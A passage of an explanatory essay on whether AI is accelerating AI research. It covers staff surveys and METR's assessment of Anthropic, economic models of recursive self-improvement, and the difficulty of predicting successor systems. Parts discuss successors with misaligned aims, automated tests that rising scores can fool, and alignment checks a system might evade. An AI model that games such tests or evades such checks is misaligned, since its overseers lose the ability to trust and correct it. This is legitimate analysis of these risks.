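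The change over time is better evidence than the 64%, because the moments and the judging method were the same for every model. With 129 moments, chance alone could easily move each percentage by about four points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. The check set gives some reassurance about using Claude as the judge, because a judge that preferred Claude's suggestions regardless of quality would have favoured them there too.

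In September, Anthropic announced that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, a figure that covers a wider range of work than any of these tests. People may not be doing the other 74% alone, since AI can do large parts of a task without leading it. Claude's share of the progress could also differ from 26%. Fixing a broken script and deciding what to train next might each count as one task, but a good decision about training could contribute more than a thousand fixed scripts.

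### Asking people how much AI helps

In Anthropic's March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower.

A fourfold gain is an extraordinary claim if taken literally. One straightforward interpretation, given in the Redwood Research blog post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, is that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI entirely if its technical employees could instead do four hours of work in every hour. They would have to code, think, write and hold meetings four times as fast. The author, writing for an AI safety organisation, considered a gain of that size very unlikely.

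Survey respondents may be reporting how fast they finish the tasks they give to AI, which is easier to estimate than how much more value they produce. In May, METR (2026) published a survey that asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Looking back, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR suspects that even these answers may be too high. Also in May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

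An experiment can avoid this problem by timing people instead of asking them. METR ran one from February to June 2025 with experienced open-source developers and found that AI tools made them about 20% slower. Sceptics still cite the result, but the tools it tested are now well over a year out of date. METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but it went wrong. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

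The developers who dropped out were probably those who gained most from AI. The trial also missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most, so METR (2026) considers its estimate a likely lower bound. The best method for measuring AI's help has therefore become harder to use as AI has become more helpful. The remaining methods are weaker, and the trial's problems are not evidence that the surveys are accurate.

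### OpenAI's agents at work

OpenAI has published figures on its researchers' AI use that don't rely on anyone's memory. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation was running AI agents for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, total agent time had been less than total human time. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

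These numbers show that researchers hand a lot of work to agents, but not how useful the results are, because an agent that runs all day and fails adds as much to the total as one that succeeds. OpenAI therefore had an AI classifier examine tasks whose outcome it could establish. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but on their own they overstate how independently the agents worked, because more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

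OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments each, with a record in August. But the company had much more computing power than in 2025, and it is hard to tell how many of the extra experiments came from better agents and how many from extra chips. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues fix their experiments saw attendance fall during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. This may be more convincing evidence of change, because researchers have no obvious reason to stop asking for help unless they are getting it somewhere else.

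### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Until November, nearly all the evidence from inside companies measured work rather than how fast the models were improving. METR's assessment of Anthropic tried to measure that speed. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the analysis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR had scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

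METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed applies to well-specified tasks. The main public evidence for this finding is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the score has grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa points out, it covers only errors in the models' scores and not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty varies across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Across that range, Anthropic's progress could have hardly sped up or nearly tripled in speed.

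Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested the gap could exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic also had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, so part of the later speed-up may just be a return to a more normal pace. As models approach full marks on more of the benchmarks, their scores become a worse guide to how much they are still improving.

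Unreleased models made a big difference to the result, and adding the latest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and then carried on at its old pace. The newer internal models make that much harder to argue, but nobody outside the company can test them.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

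A company can speed up for reasons other than automation, such as buying more chips or hiring better people. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models didn't explain the change. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026, it guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Four-fifths of a doubling is a factor of about 1.7 (2^0.8) if the causes multiply, or 1.8 if they add. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also put AI's contribution at 1.7. They work at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and even they were surprised by the result. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their model's forecasts had given a speed-up of that size less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

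The 80% figure is much less certain than the finding of acceleration. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and both may be right about their own teams.

Readers can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what is holding research back. Readers would need this material to separate AI's contribution from other causes. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended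 them.

There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement anyway. Mowshowitz notes that its team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it is less likely that they saw it because they expected to. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. But METR depends on companies for access, and it acknowledged that it could lose that access if it criticised redactions.

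Inside access also revealed that Anthropic's public statements, though not false, had obscured how close its estimated speed-up from AI was to a doubling. The public version of the company's August risk report described the speed-up as significant but less than a doubling. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

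### Faster researchers and faster progress

In October, Anthropic's staff estimated in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence because people voted with emoji. The estimate is far higher than a doubling in the pace of progress, but the two figures measure different things, and Cotra has worked out how they might be consistent.

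A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the training uses that power. Researchers improve only the efficiency. Suppose computing power and efficiency each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four without buying chips any faster, researchers would have to find efficiency improvements three times as fast, so that efficiency contributes three units instead of one. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that they would have to work two to three times as fast.

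Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple Cobb–Douglas model where labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it requires nine times the labour. Cotra's range is about four to nine times the labour. Later improvements take more work because the easiest are made first, so she raises her estimate of the speed-up needed today to around tenfold.

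This is close to the 12 from the Slack polls, which Cotra finds surprising. The agreement isn't strong confirmation, because the calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. If labour mattered twice as much as experiments, tripling discoveries would take only about five times the labour. The calculation is more useful for showing that a gain in researchers' productivity can produce a much smaller gain in progress. With labour and experiments weighted equally, as before, a fourfold gain in researchers' output, like the one Anthropic's staff reported in March, would only double the rate of discovery and make overall progress 1.5 times as fast.

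### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI runs benchmarks independently of AI companies, so its results provide a check on Anthropic's. In August 2026, Epoch's results showed no recent speed-up in AI capabilities, while Anthropic's own data showed a faster trend with its Mythos models. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, took the disagreement as a sign that evidence of acceleration was still limited.

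The two results are compatible. Anthropic can speed up without the whole field speeding up, especially if it started behind its rivals, and METR's lower figure of 1.4 with all developers included suggests that this partly explains the difference. A public index also can't include unreleased models. It takes several new models to distinguish a steeper trend from a single good release, so a speed-up that began in late 2025 might not have been visible by August. For the same reason, a few strong releases could overturn the August result. That result was decent evidence against a large acceleration across the field by that summer, but much weaker evidence against one inside Anthropic.

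An acceleration in the index wouldn't prove that automation had caused it either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The apparent cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. That was a change in how people built AI, and it might have sped up progress in much the same way even if AI had written none of the code.

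### Whether the loop feeds itself

Even if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, that progress may still depend on people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". For progress to sustain itself, improvements to AI would have to make it better at finding further improvements, by enough to make up for the easy ones running out.

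A start-up called Weco AI has tested a small version of AI that builds AI. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave one AI agent the job of rewriting the code of another, which did research tasks such as training models and designing algorithms. The system kept a rewrite only if the new agent scored higher on data that it couldn't see while it worked. Every version had the same budget, so an agent couldn't score higher by spending more.

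Over eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks not used in the selection, including a weather-forecasting task unlike its earlier tasks. Two further runs also produced improvements, with two and four accepted rewrites. This is good evidence that an AI system can repeatedly improve a research agent without human help, and that the improvements aren't specific to one test.

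The experiment is much weaker evidence of a self-reinforcing loop, in which improved agents get better at making further improvements. The language models inside the agents never changed, and the original agent, built by people, proposed the rewrites throughout the main run. The improved agents were better only at research tasks. Srikanth and colleagues then had one of the improved agents propose rewrites. The system accepted some of them, but the results were too noisy, and further runs too expensive, to tell whether it was any better at this than the original agent.

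## Whether the feedback accelerates or fades

Weco AI's experiment couldn't settle whether an improved AI system gets better at making further improvements. Even if it does, progress may slow, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first and each later one takes more work. Economists have a fairly simple model for working out which effect is stronger.

### A model of compounding research

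Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much useful thinking it gets out of a fixed stock of chips. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or the same number of correspondingly better ones. Let E be the research effort that goes into improving the software. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, in which the growth rate of A is proportional to

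E^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. It is probably lower, because researchers get in each other's way and duplicate work. Trammell points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that a second factory can double output by making the same goods, while a second copy of the same paper is nearly worthless. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5, software that is four times as good improves at half the rate for the same effort.

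While people do the research, E depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, E grows in proportion to A, because better software means more or better researchers. Substituting A for E makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth therefore speeds up as the software improves if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. The usual measure is the ratio r = λ/β, which is above 1 when growth speeds up.

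The ratio r is also the number of times software doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use this meaning in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

In this model, each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes 30 days. If r is 1.2, then β is 0.5 and each doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the last, so the second takes about 28 days. If r is 0.7, then β is about 0.86 and each doubling takes about 1.2 times as long as the last, so the second takes about 36 days.

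| Doubling of software | r = 1.2 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30 days | 30 days |
| 2nd | 28 days | 36 days |
| 5th | 23 days | 61 days |
| 10th | 16 days | 149 days |
| First ten together | 224 days | 760 days |

When r is 1.2, the total time is the length of the first doubling, about one month, multiplied by 1 + 0.933 + 0.933² and so on. The sum approaches 1/(1 − 0.933), or about 15, so infinitely many doublings take about 15 months in the model.

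Even if the feedback fades, progress won't necessarily be slow. With r at 0.7, ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times better, take only a little over two years. That figure depends on the 30-day start, which is an assumption.

Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on r, but λ affects how sharply it does so. Forethought's own examples leave out duplicated work, which amounts to setting λ at 1. With r at 0.7, each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, rather than 20% longer, and software improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year.

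### Why the explosion has to end

The accelerating case can't continue indefinitely, because a finite number of chips can't do an infinite amount of useful work. Near the end of the 15 months, software in the model doubles in less time than anyone would need to test it, and eventually in less time than a signal takes to cross a chip.

In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of growth as hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing. They note that in finite systems, frictions typically slow such growth long before it reaches infinity, producing an S-shaped curve. They don't know where those frictions would begin for AI research.

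Some software has a clear limit on how much it can improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, so better engineering can at most double its speed. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still improve much further. Forethought cites an analysis of algorithms of all kinds, including many outside AI, in which close to half of the algorithm families had seen basically no improvement on large problems over several decades, while about a quarter had doubled in efficiency more than once a year on average.

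At the physical limit, r would be zero because no amount of research would help. Forethought sees no good reason to think that the first AI systems able to do all AI research would be close to that limit. Humans are presumably just the first creatures on Earth clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible. Training those systems will also probably take far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, so there should be a lot of room to make it more efficient. These are good reasons to think better software is possible, but weaker reasons to think research would find it quickly.

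### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before full automation by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. If software doubles twice in the time it takes cumulative effort to double once, r is 2.

The estimate Forethought considers most relevant comes from Epoch AI's work on image recognition, which put r at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing systems learn from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Most of the central estimates are above 1, but the range for image recognition also includes values below 1.

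Forethought then adjusts for things these figures leave out. Techniques applied after a model's main training might as much as double r, and new abilities, as opposed to more efficient versions of old ones, might plausibly double it again. This gives a best guess of 1 to 4. But all the data come from years when researchers' computing power was also growing. Assuming fixed hardware, Forethought lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2.

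These adjustments are as large as the difference they are meant to detect, so someone who accepted the measurements but guessed slightly different adjustments could easily get an estimate on the other side of 1. Forethought concludes that an explosion driven by software alone is "at least decently likely", and that nobody can be confident either way. The second claim seems better supported than the first.

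Cunningham and colleagues consider the present, when AI does only part of the research. Progress accelerates by itself only if the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The first is r. The second is how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable, and the third is how much more capable AI becomes when its software gets more efficient. After full automation, in the simple model above, the product of the second and third is 1, so only r determines whether progress accelerates.

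They set r at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort had each been roughly tripling every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises about 6.5 points each time training becomes 2.7 times as efficient. So each extra point would need to raise research effort by about 15% (1/6.5). One point is the gap between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

The actual gain per point looks smaller than the threshold. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Opus 4.8. If they went from no help to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March, each point was worth about 9%. Reaching the threshold would have required about a tenfold gain over those 16 points. Staff gave a figure of about 12 in October's Slack polls, but that was for a later model, which presumably scored higher and so would need more than a tenfold gain.

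The 15% threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that software efficiency, counting every stage of training, grows tenfold a year. Using that figure would roughly double r and lower the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% would exceed. Other corrections would lower r and raise the threshold. The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, and research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, since OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort grows faster but progress stays the same, r is lower.

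In a METR note with the same title as the paper they co-wrote, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. According to the paper, the gain per point is probably rising, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A result below the threshold this year is therefore only weak evidence that next year's will be below it too.

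### Whether chips hold everything back

AI systems that do research would still need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If software improved while the number of chips stayed fixed, a company might have millions of highly capable AI researchers but too few chips to run their experiments.

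How bad this would be depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. A standard formula makes progress equal to

(½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where L is research labour, K is computing power for experiments, and ρ measures how easily one substitutes for the other. When ρ is negative, each needs the other. Hold K at 1 and let L grow without limit. The first term disappears, which leaves a maximum of 2^(−1/ρ).

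With ρ at −0.2, the maximum is 2^5, or 32 times the original pace. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a maximum of about 30 for the same value. With ρ at −0.5 the maximum is only 4, and with ρ at −0.1 it is more than a thousand. A modest change in ρ therefore turns the shortage of chips from a severe limit into a minor one. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the main attempt to estimate ρ from real data was inconclusive.

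Forethought thinks AI researchers would find ways around the shortage. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. If someone learned to train a model as good as GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Researchers can also learn from small trials. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Tireless AI researchers could also check every experiment for bugs before it starts and stop it as soon as the answer is clear.

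This argument's weak point is that small experiments may not reveal the improvements that matter. Cunningham and colleagues accept evidence that past algorithmic progress helped large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, better algorithms stop helping at all once they need more chips than are available. But developers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they kept buying more chips. An AI system stuck with fixed hardware would look for different ones, and there are no historical data on how well it would do.

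Hardware probably won't stay fixed. Better models bring in more money, which buys more chips to train even better models. This could keep the software feedback loop going, although data centres and power plants take much longer to build than software does.

Training takes time as well as chips. Even a perfectly designed large model can take months to train. Forethought suggests using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If software becomes 30 times as efficient, a company could make its next run a third as long and still train a model with ten times as much effective computing power. Acceleration could then continue, but only as long as the company was willing to give up some capability in each generation to get the next one sooner.

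### A reproduction number for AI research

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) compares the problem to an epidemic. A disease spreads if each case causes more than one new case. Similarly, AI research becomes self-reinforcing if a small improvement in AI leads, one development cycle later, to more than enough extra research to offset the increased difficulty of the next improvements.

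Burtsev's reproduction number is the extra research productivity that a better system could provide, multiplied by the fraction that actually reaches its successor and divided by how quickly progress gets harder. Suppose a small improvement to a company's AI could raise research productivity by 3%, but half of the benefit is lost because people can't review or integrate the AI's work fast enough, and further progress becomes 2% harder. The reproduction number is 1.5/2, or 0.75, which is below 1, so the effect fades. If the company kept the same AI model but improved its review process so that 80% of the benefit got through, the number would be 1.2 and the effect would grow.

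The danger is hard to infer from the speed of progress alone. In Burtsev's basic model, doubling research spending speeds up improvements but also uses up the easy ones faster, so the reproduction number stays the same. A rich company could therefore make very rapid progress that would never sustain itself, while another company's reproduction number could pass 1 without anything seeming unusual for a while.

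Burtsev and Forethought seem to disagree about chips. Forethought argues that fixed hardware can push r below 1 and so prevent an explosion. Burtsev argues that a shortage of chips limits which systems anyone can run but doesn't by itself change whether the feedback amplifies. Much of the disagreement comes from what they count as a shortage. Burtsev accepts that more computing power can raise the reproduction number if it makes AI more useful to research or gets more improvements into the next model, and that it can speed up the amplification by shortening the cycle. Forethought is worried about losing these same effects.

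The two differ on how much cycle length matters. In Burtsev's model, it puts a hard limit on the speed of amplification. If the reproduction number is 2 and a cycle takes six months, an initial gain can at most double every six months, however much research the company does in between. Going faster requires a shorter cycle or a higher reproduction number.

Burtsev also simulated several futures. With no feedback, human-level AI arrives after 24 years and superintelligence 72 years after that. Weak feedback that always stays below 1 still brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years. The strongest feedback shortens the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence to less than half a year. Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to show different patterns, so the dates aren't forecasts. In every simulation with a strong enough loop, amplification stops as the remaining improvements get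 harder, though a new kind of AI could restart it.

The loop can also run through several companies. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published research, departing staff or products. Their combined reproduction number is 1.1, so the feedback accelerates across the industry, but someone who assessed either company alone would conclude that it fades.

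### The tasks AI can't do

All of these models become less explosive if AI remains unable to do some essential part of the work. Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to describe this. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose AI speeds up 90% of AI research by a factor of 100. The remaining 10% takes as long as it always did, and the automated part now takes 0.9% of the original time. The whole job takes 10.9% of the original time, so research is only about nine times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would get it only to ten.

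Moving people onto the difficult tasks doesn't escape this limit, because the ninefold gain already assumes that researchers spend nearly all of their time on the 10%. Hiring more researchers would help, and so would automating a little more of the work. If AI could speed up 99% of the work by the same factor, research would be about 50 times as fast. This is why people who expect AI to master the last few difficult tasks soon make such different predictions from people who don't.

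Amdahl's law also assumes that research needs its tasks in fixed proportions. If researchers can make up for having fewer good ideas by running many more experiments, the gain is larger. The Cobb–Douglas function from the previous section allows this, and the same figures of 90% and 100-fold give a gain of 100^0.9, or about 63-fold. Real research is probably somewhere in between, because running many more experiments can sometimes replace a clever idea but is a poor substitute for knowing which problem is worth solving.

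### Four pictures of the future

Toner and colleagues found that people at the Georgetown workshop often misunderstood each other because they had different pictures of automation in mind, and the report describes four of them.

In the explosion, AI takes over more of the research over time. It might add 20% to productivity at first, then multiply it by 10, 100 and 1,000. Tasks that are hard to automate slow progress only briefly, because faster progress soon produces an AI that can do them. In the fizzle, AI also takes over more of the research, but the improvements it finds aren't enough to keep the process going, and capabilities level off fairly early. Roughly, r is above 1 in the explosion and below 1 in the fizzle.

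In the Amdahl's law picture, AI does some kinds of work extremely well and others not at all. It might write all the code and run all the experiments but be unable to come up with a new research programme. Progress then continues at a manageable pace, with people closely involved.

The last picture is an expanding pie. AI takes over today's tasks, but researchers keep discovering that further progress requires new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. A researcher who used to write training code might instead design tests for the AI systems that now write it. Progress could be very fast, but people would remain central. Toner and colleagues adapted their diagrams of this picture and the Amdahl's law picture from Sayash Kapoor.

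Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", which are easy to mistake for an explosion. In a growth spurt, AI quickly improves the parts of training that are easy to measure and check. Suppose two steps in training use equal amounts of computing power and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that step's computing power to zero would halve the total, and then progress would stop until someone improved the other step. Until then, the company would see the total falling quickly, with no sign that progress was about to stop.

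### Data that fit both views

Toner and colleagues found that evidence may not settle the dispute in advance, because each side can explain away results that don't fit its view.

Amdahl's law shows how both sides can be reasonable. Suppose AI does its share of research 100 times as fast as people, and that share rises from 50% to 80% and then 90%. Research as a whole becomes about 2, 5 and then 9 times as fast as it was without AI. It stops accelerating if AI's share never passes 90%, but becomes about 50 times as fast if the share reaches 99%. Because the two cases are identical up to 90%, even careful measurements of past progress couldn't distinguish them.

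Early in the growth model, it is similarly hard to tell whether the feedback is accelerating or fading. In the table above, the second doubling takes 28 days in the accelerating case and 36 in the fading one. Real measurements of AI progress are much too noisy to detect an eight-day difference, especially while companies are also hiring people and buying chips. The difference is obvious by the tenth doubling, but by then software has improved a thousandfold.

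The finding is limited, however, because the workshop took place in July 2025 and the participants were predicting how they would interpret future evidence. An explanation that works for one surprising result becomes less convincing with each new surprise. Someone who says AI has automated only the easy tasks needs to say which tasks are hard, because otherwise no result could disprove the claim.

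### What could tell the pictures apart

The most useful evidence would show whether each improvement in AI makes the next one easier. Burtsev recommends looking for this across successive development cycles instead of watching how steeply benchmark scores rise. Cunningham and colleagues similarly suggest an experiment to measure how much more researchers achieve with a more capable AI. A company could randomly give some staff its newest model and others the previous one. Because everyone would have an AI, this might avoid the problem that spoiled METR's trial, in which developers refused to work without one. If the gain per point on the index rose from 9% towards 15% and beyond, the explosion would become much more plausible. If it stayed flat or fell while AI did more of the work, that would support the fizzle.

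Another clue to whether the feedback will accelerate or fade is how much progress AI makes with additional spending. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test from July 2026 in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. People's improvements were expensive, at about $2,500 for each 1% speed-up, but their returns to spending lasted longer. The result comes from one run on one task, so it is weak evidence about AI research in general. Repeating the test with each new model would be more informative, because it would show whether the point where progress levels off keeps moving.

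A company could test whether chips are the real obstacle by varying how much labour and computing power different teams receive, but that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If extra researchers would barely help without extra chips, an unlimited supply of AI researchers probably wouldn't help much either. Managers may guess badly, but they already weigh researchers against computing power whenever they set a budget.

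None of these tests distinguishes the Amdahl's law picture from the expanding pie, but knowing how researchers spend their time would help. If the same few tasks take up more and more of their time, AI probably can't do those tasks. If their time goes to tasks that didn't exist a year earlier, the pie is expanding. In an explosion, AI would take over the old tasks and the new ones, leaving people with less and less work that affected the result.

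Evidence is hardest to get for tasks at the top of the ladder, such as setting a research direction. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for these tasks or for proposing ideas. They suggest timing how long AI takes to move from each rung to the next, which might give a rough idea of when it will reach the top. Direct evidence on the top rung may not appear until shortly before AI can do all of the research.

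## Why successor systems are hard to predict

Even someone who knew exactly how fast AI would improve wouldn't know what systems several generations from now could do or what goals they would pursue, because other AI systems would have designed them, perhaps with methods no person had thought of. But people can sometimes predict a system well without understanding everything it does. In the standard example, people can predict that a strong chess program will beat them even if they don't understand its moves.

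### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Vinge's principle, named after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, is the idea that in any field too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. *Vinge's Principle*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making those moves. Deep Blue's programmers weren't that good at chess, so they couldn't have predicted them all.

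Deep Blue's programmers could still predict that it would beat them. As a chess program gets stronger, people become less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. According to *Vingean reflection*, a companion article on Arbital, the programmers were confident because they understood how Deep Blue searched through possible continuations and knew that it was searching for a win.

A reader commenting on the first article objects that someone with enough time and paper could work through Deep Blue's calculations by hand and get every move right. That is true, and it means the principle applies only to prediction without the machine's help. Developers test existing AI systems by running them to see what they do. But nobody can run a successor that doesn't exist yet, and tests cover only the situations the testers thought of.

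Suppose spectators know a chess program is extremely strong but don't know whether its programmers designed it to win or to lose. They can't predict the result. Making the program stronger doesn't help them, because it gets better at whichever one it was designed to do.

Deep Blue's programmers wrote its goal into the code. Nobody does this with a model like Claude, whose aims come from training and may be misaligned. If AI systems designed the training for several generations, people might know even less about where the latest system's aims came from. They could predict that a very capable system would probably achieve its aims, but this would be reassuring only if they knew what those aims were.

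### How an AI could trust its successor

An AI that designs a more capable successor has the same problem as Deep Blue's programmers, since it has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) introduces a technical report on this problem, in which the institute's Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares asked how an agent could reason reliably about later versions of itself.

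The agent can't check the successor's actions one at a time, so it has to show something general, such as that every action will serve the original goal. The natural argument is that the successor will act only on what it has proved, and that whatever it proves is true. But a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of related problems, describes the resulting dilemma. Agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning are inconsistent, while those that do so for no reason tend to be consistent but unreliable, and may put off a task forever because they can always do it later.

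These results cover only limited kinds of agent, and frontier developers use tests, not mathematical proofs, to decide whether a new model is good enough. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic test of the changes an AI system proposes to itself can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof uses a program that contains a copy of the test and runs it on its own code. The program then works badly if the test accepts it and well if the test rejects it.

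That program is contrived, and a time limit on testing rules it out, but a time limit creates a more ordinary problem. In a version of their second example, an AI system can solve 100 tasks, but none within the limit, so its measured score is 0. Each new version looks like an improvement because it solves one more task quickly, but it also loses the ability to solve another one at all. After 50 updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 50, while the number of tasks the system can solve has fallen from 100 to 50.

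Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the test with a much longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. Their theorem doesn't apply to tests that rely on human judgement, though people can make mistakes too.

### Keeping a trait for 50 generations

A trait that each AI system is likely to pass on to its successor can still disappear over many generations. Suppose developers want every generation to have some trait, such as honesty about its own mistakes, and each generation passes it on with probability p, independently of the others. The trait then survives n generations with probability p^n. For 50 generations, that probability is 0.61 if p is 0.99 and 0.08 if p is 0.95.

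These figures depend heavily on the assumption that each generation keeps or loses the trait independently of the others. Suppose instead that the only uncertainty is whether a training method works at all, and there is a 95% chance that it does. If it works once, it works every time, so the trait has a 95% chance of surviving 50 generations. Real generations would share some methods and data, so the true chance is probably somewhere in between. The chance of losing the trait could also rise in later generations, since a method that works on today's models may fail on much more capable ones.

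Checking each model also makes a big difference. If developers catch nine in ten losses and fix the model before it builds anything, a 5% chance of loss per generation becomes a 0.5% chance of an unnoticed loss. The trait then has a 78% chance of surviving 50 generations.

Developers may also be able to restore a lost trait. Suppose each generation that has the trait has a 5% chance of failing to pass it on, and developers have a 50% chance of restoring it in the generation after one that lacks it. In the long run, the share of generations with the trait settles at about 91% (0.5/0.55). But if a model without the trait helps to run the checks and the chance of repair falls to 5%, the share settles at 50%.

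*SAHOO* (2026) proposes checking a system as it improves itself, using an index that tracks changes in meaning, wording, structure and distribution. The system improved on three kinds of benchmark task while its alignment stayed stable. It is not yet known whether the index would work against a system trying to evade it.

### What models inherit

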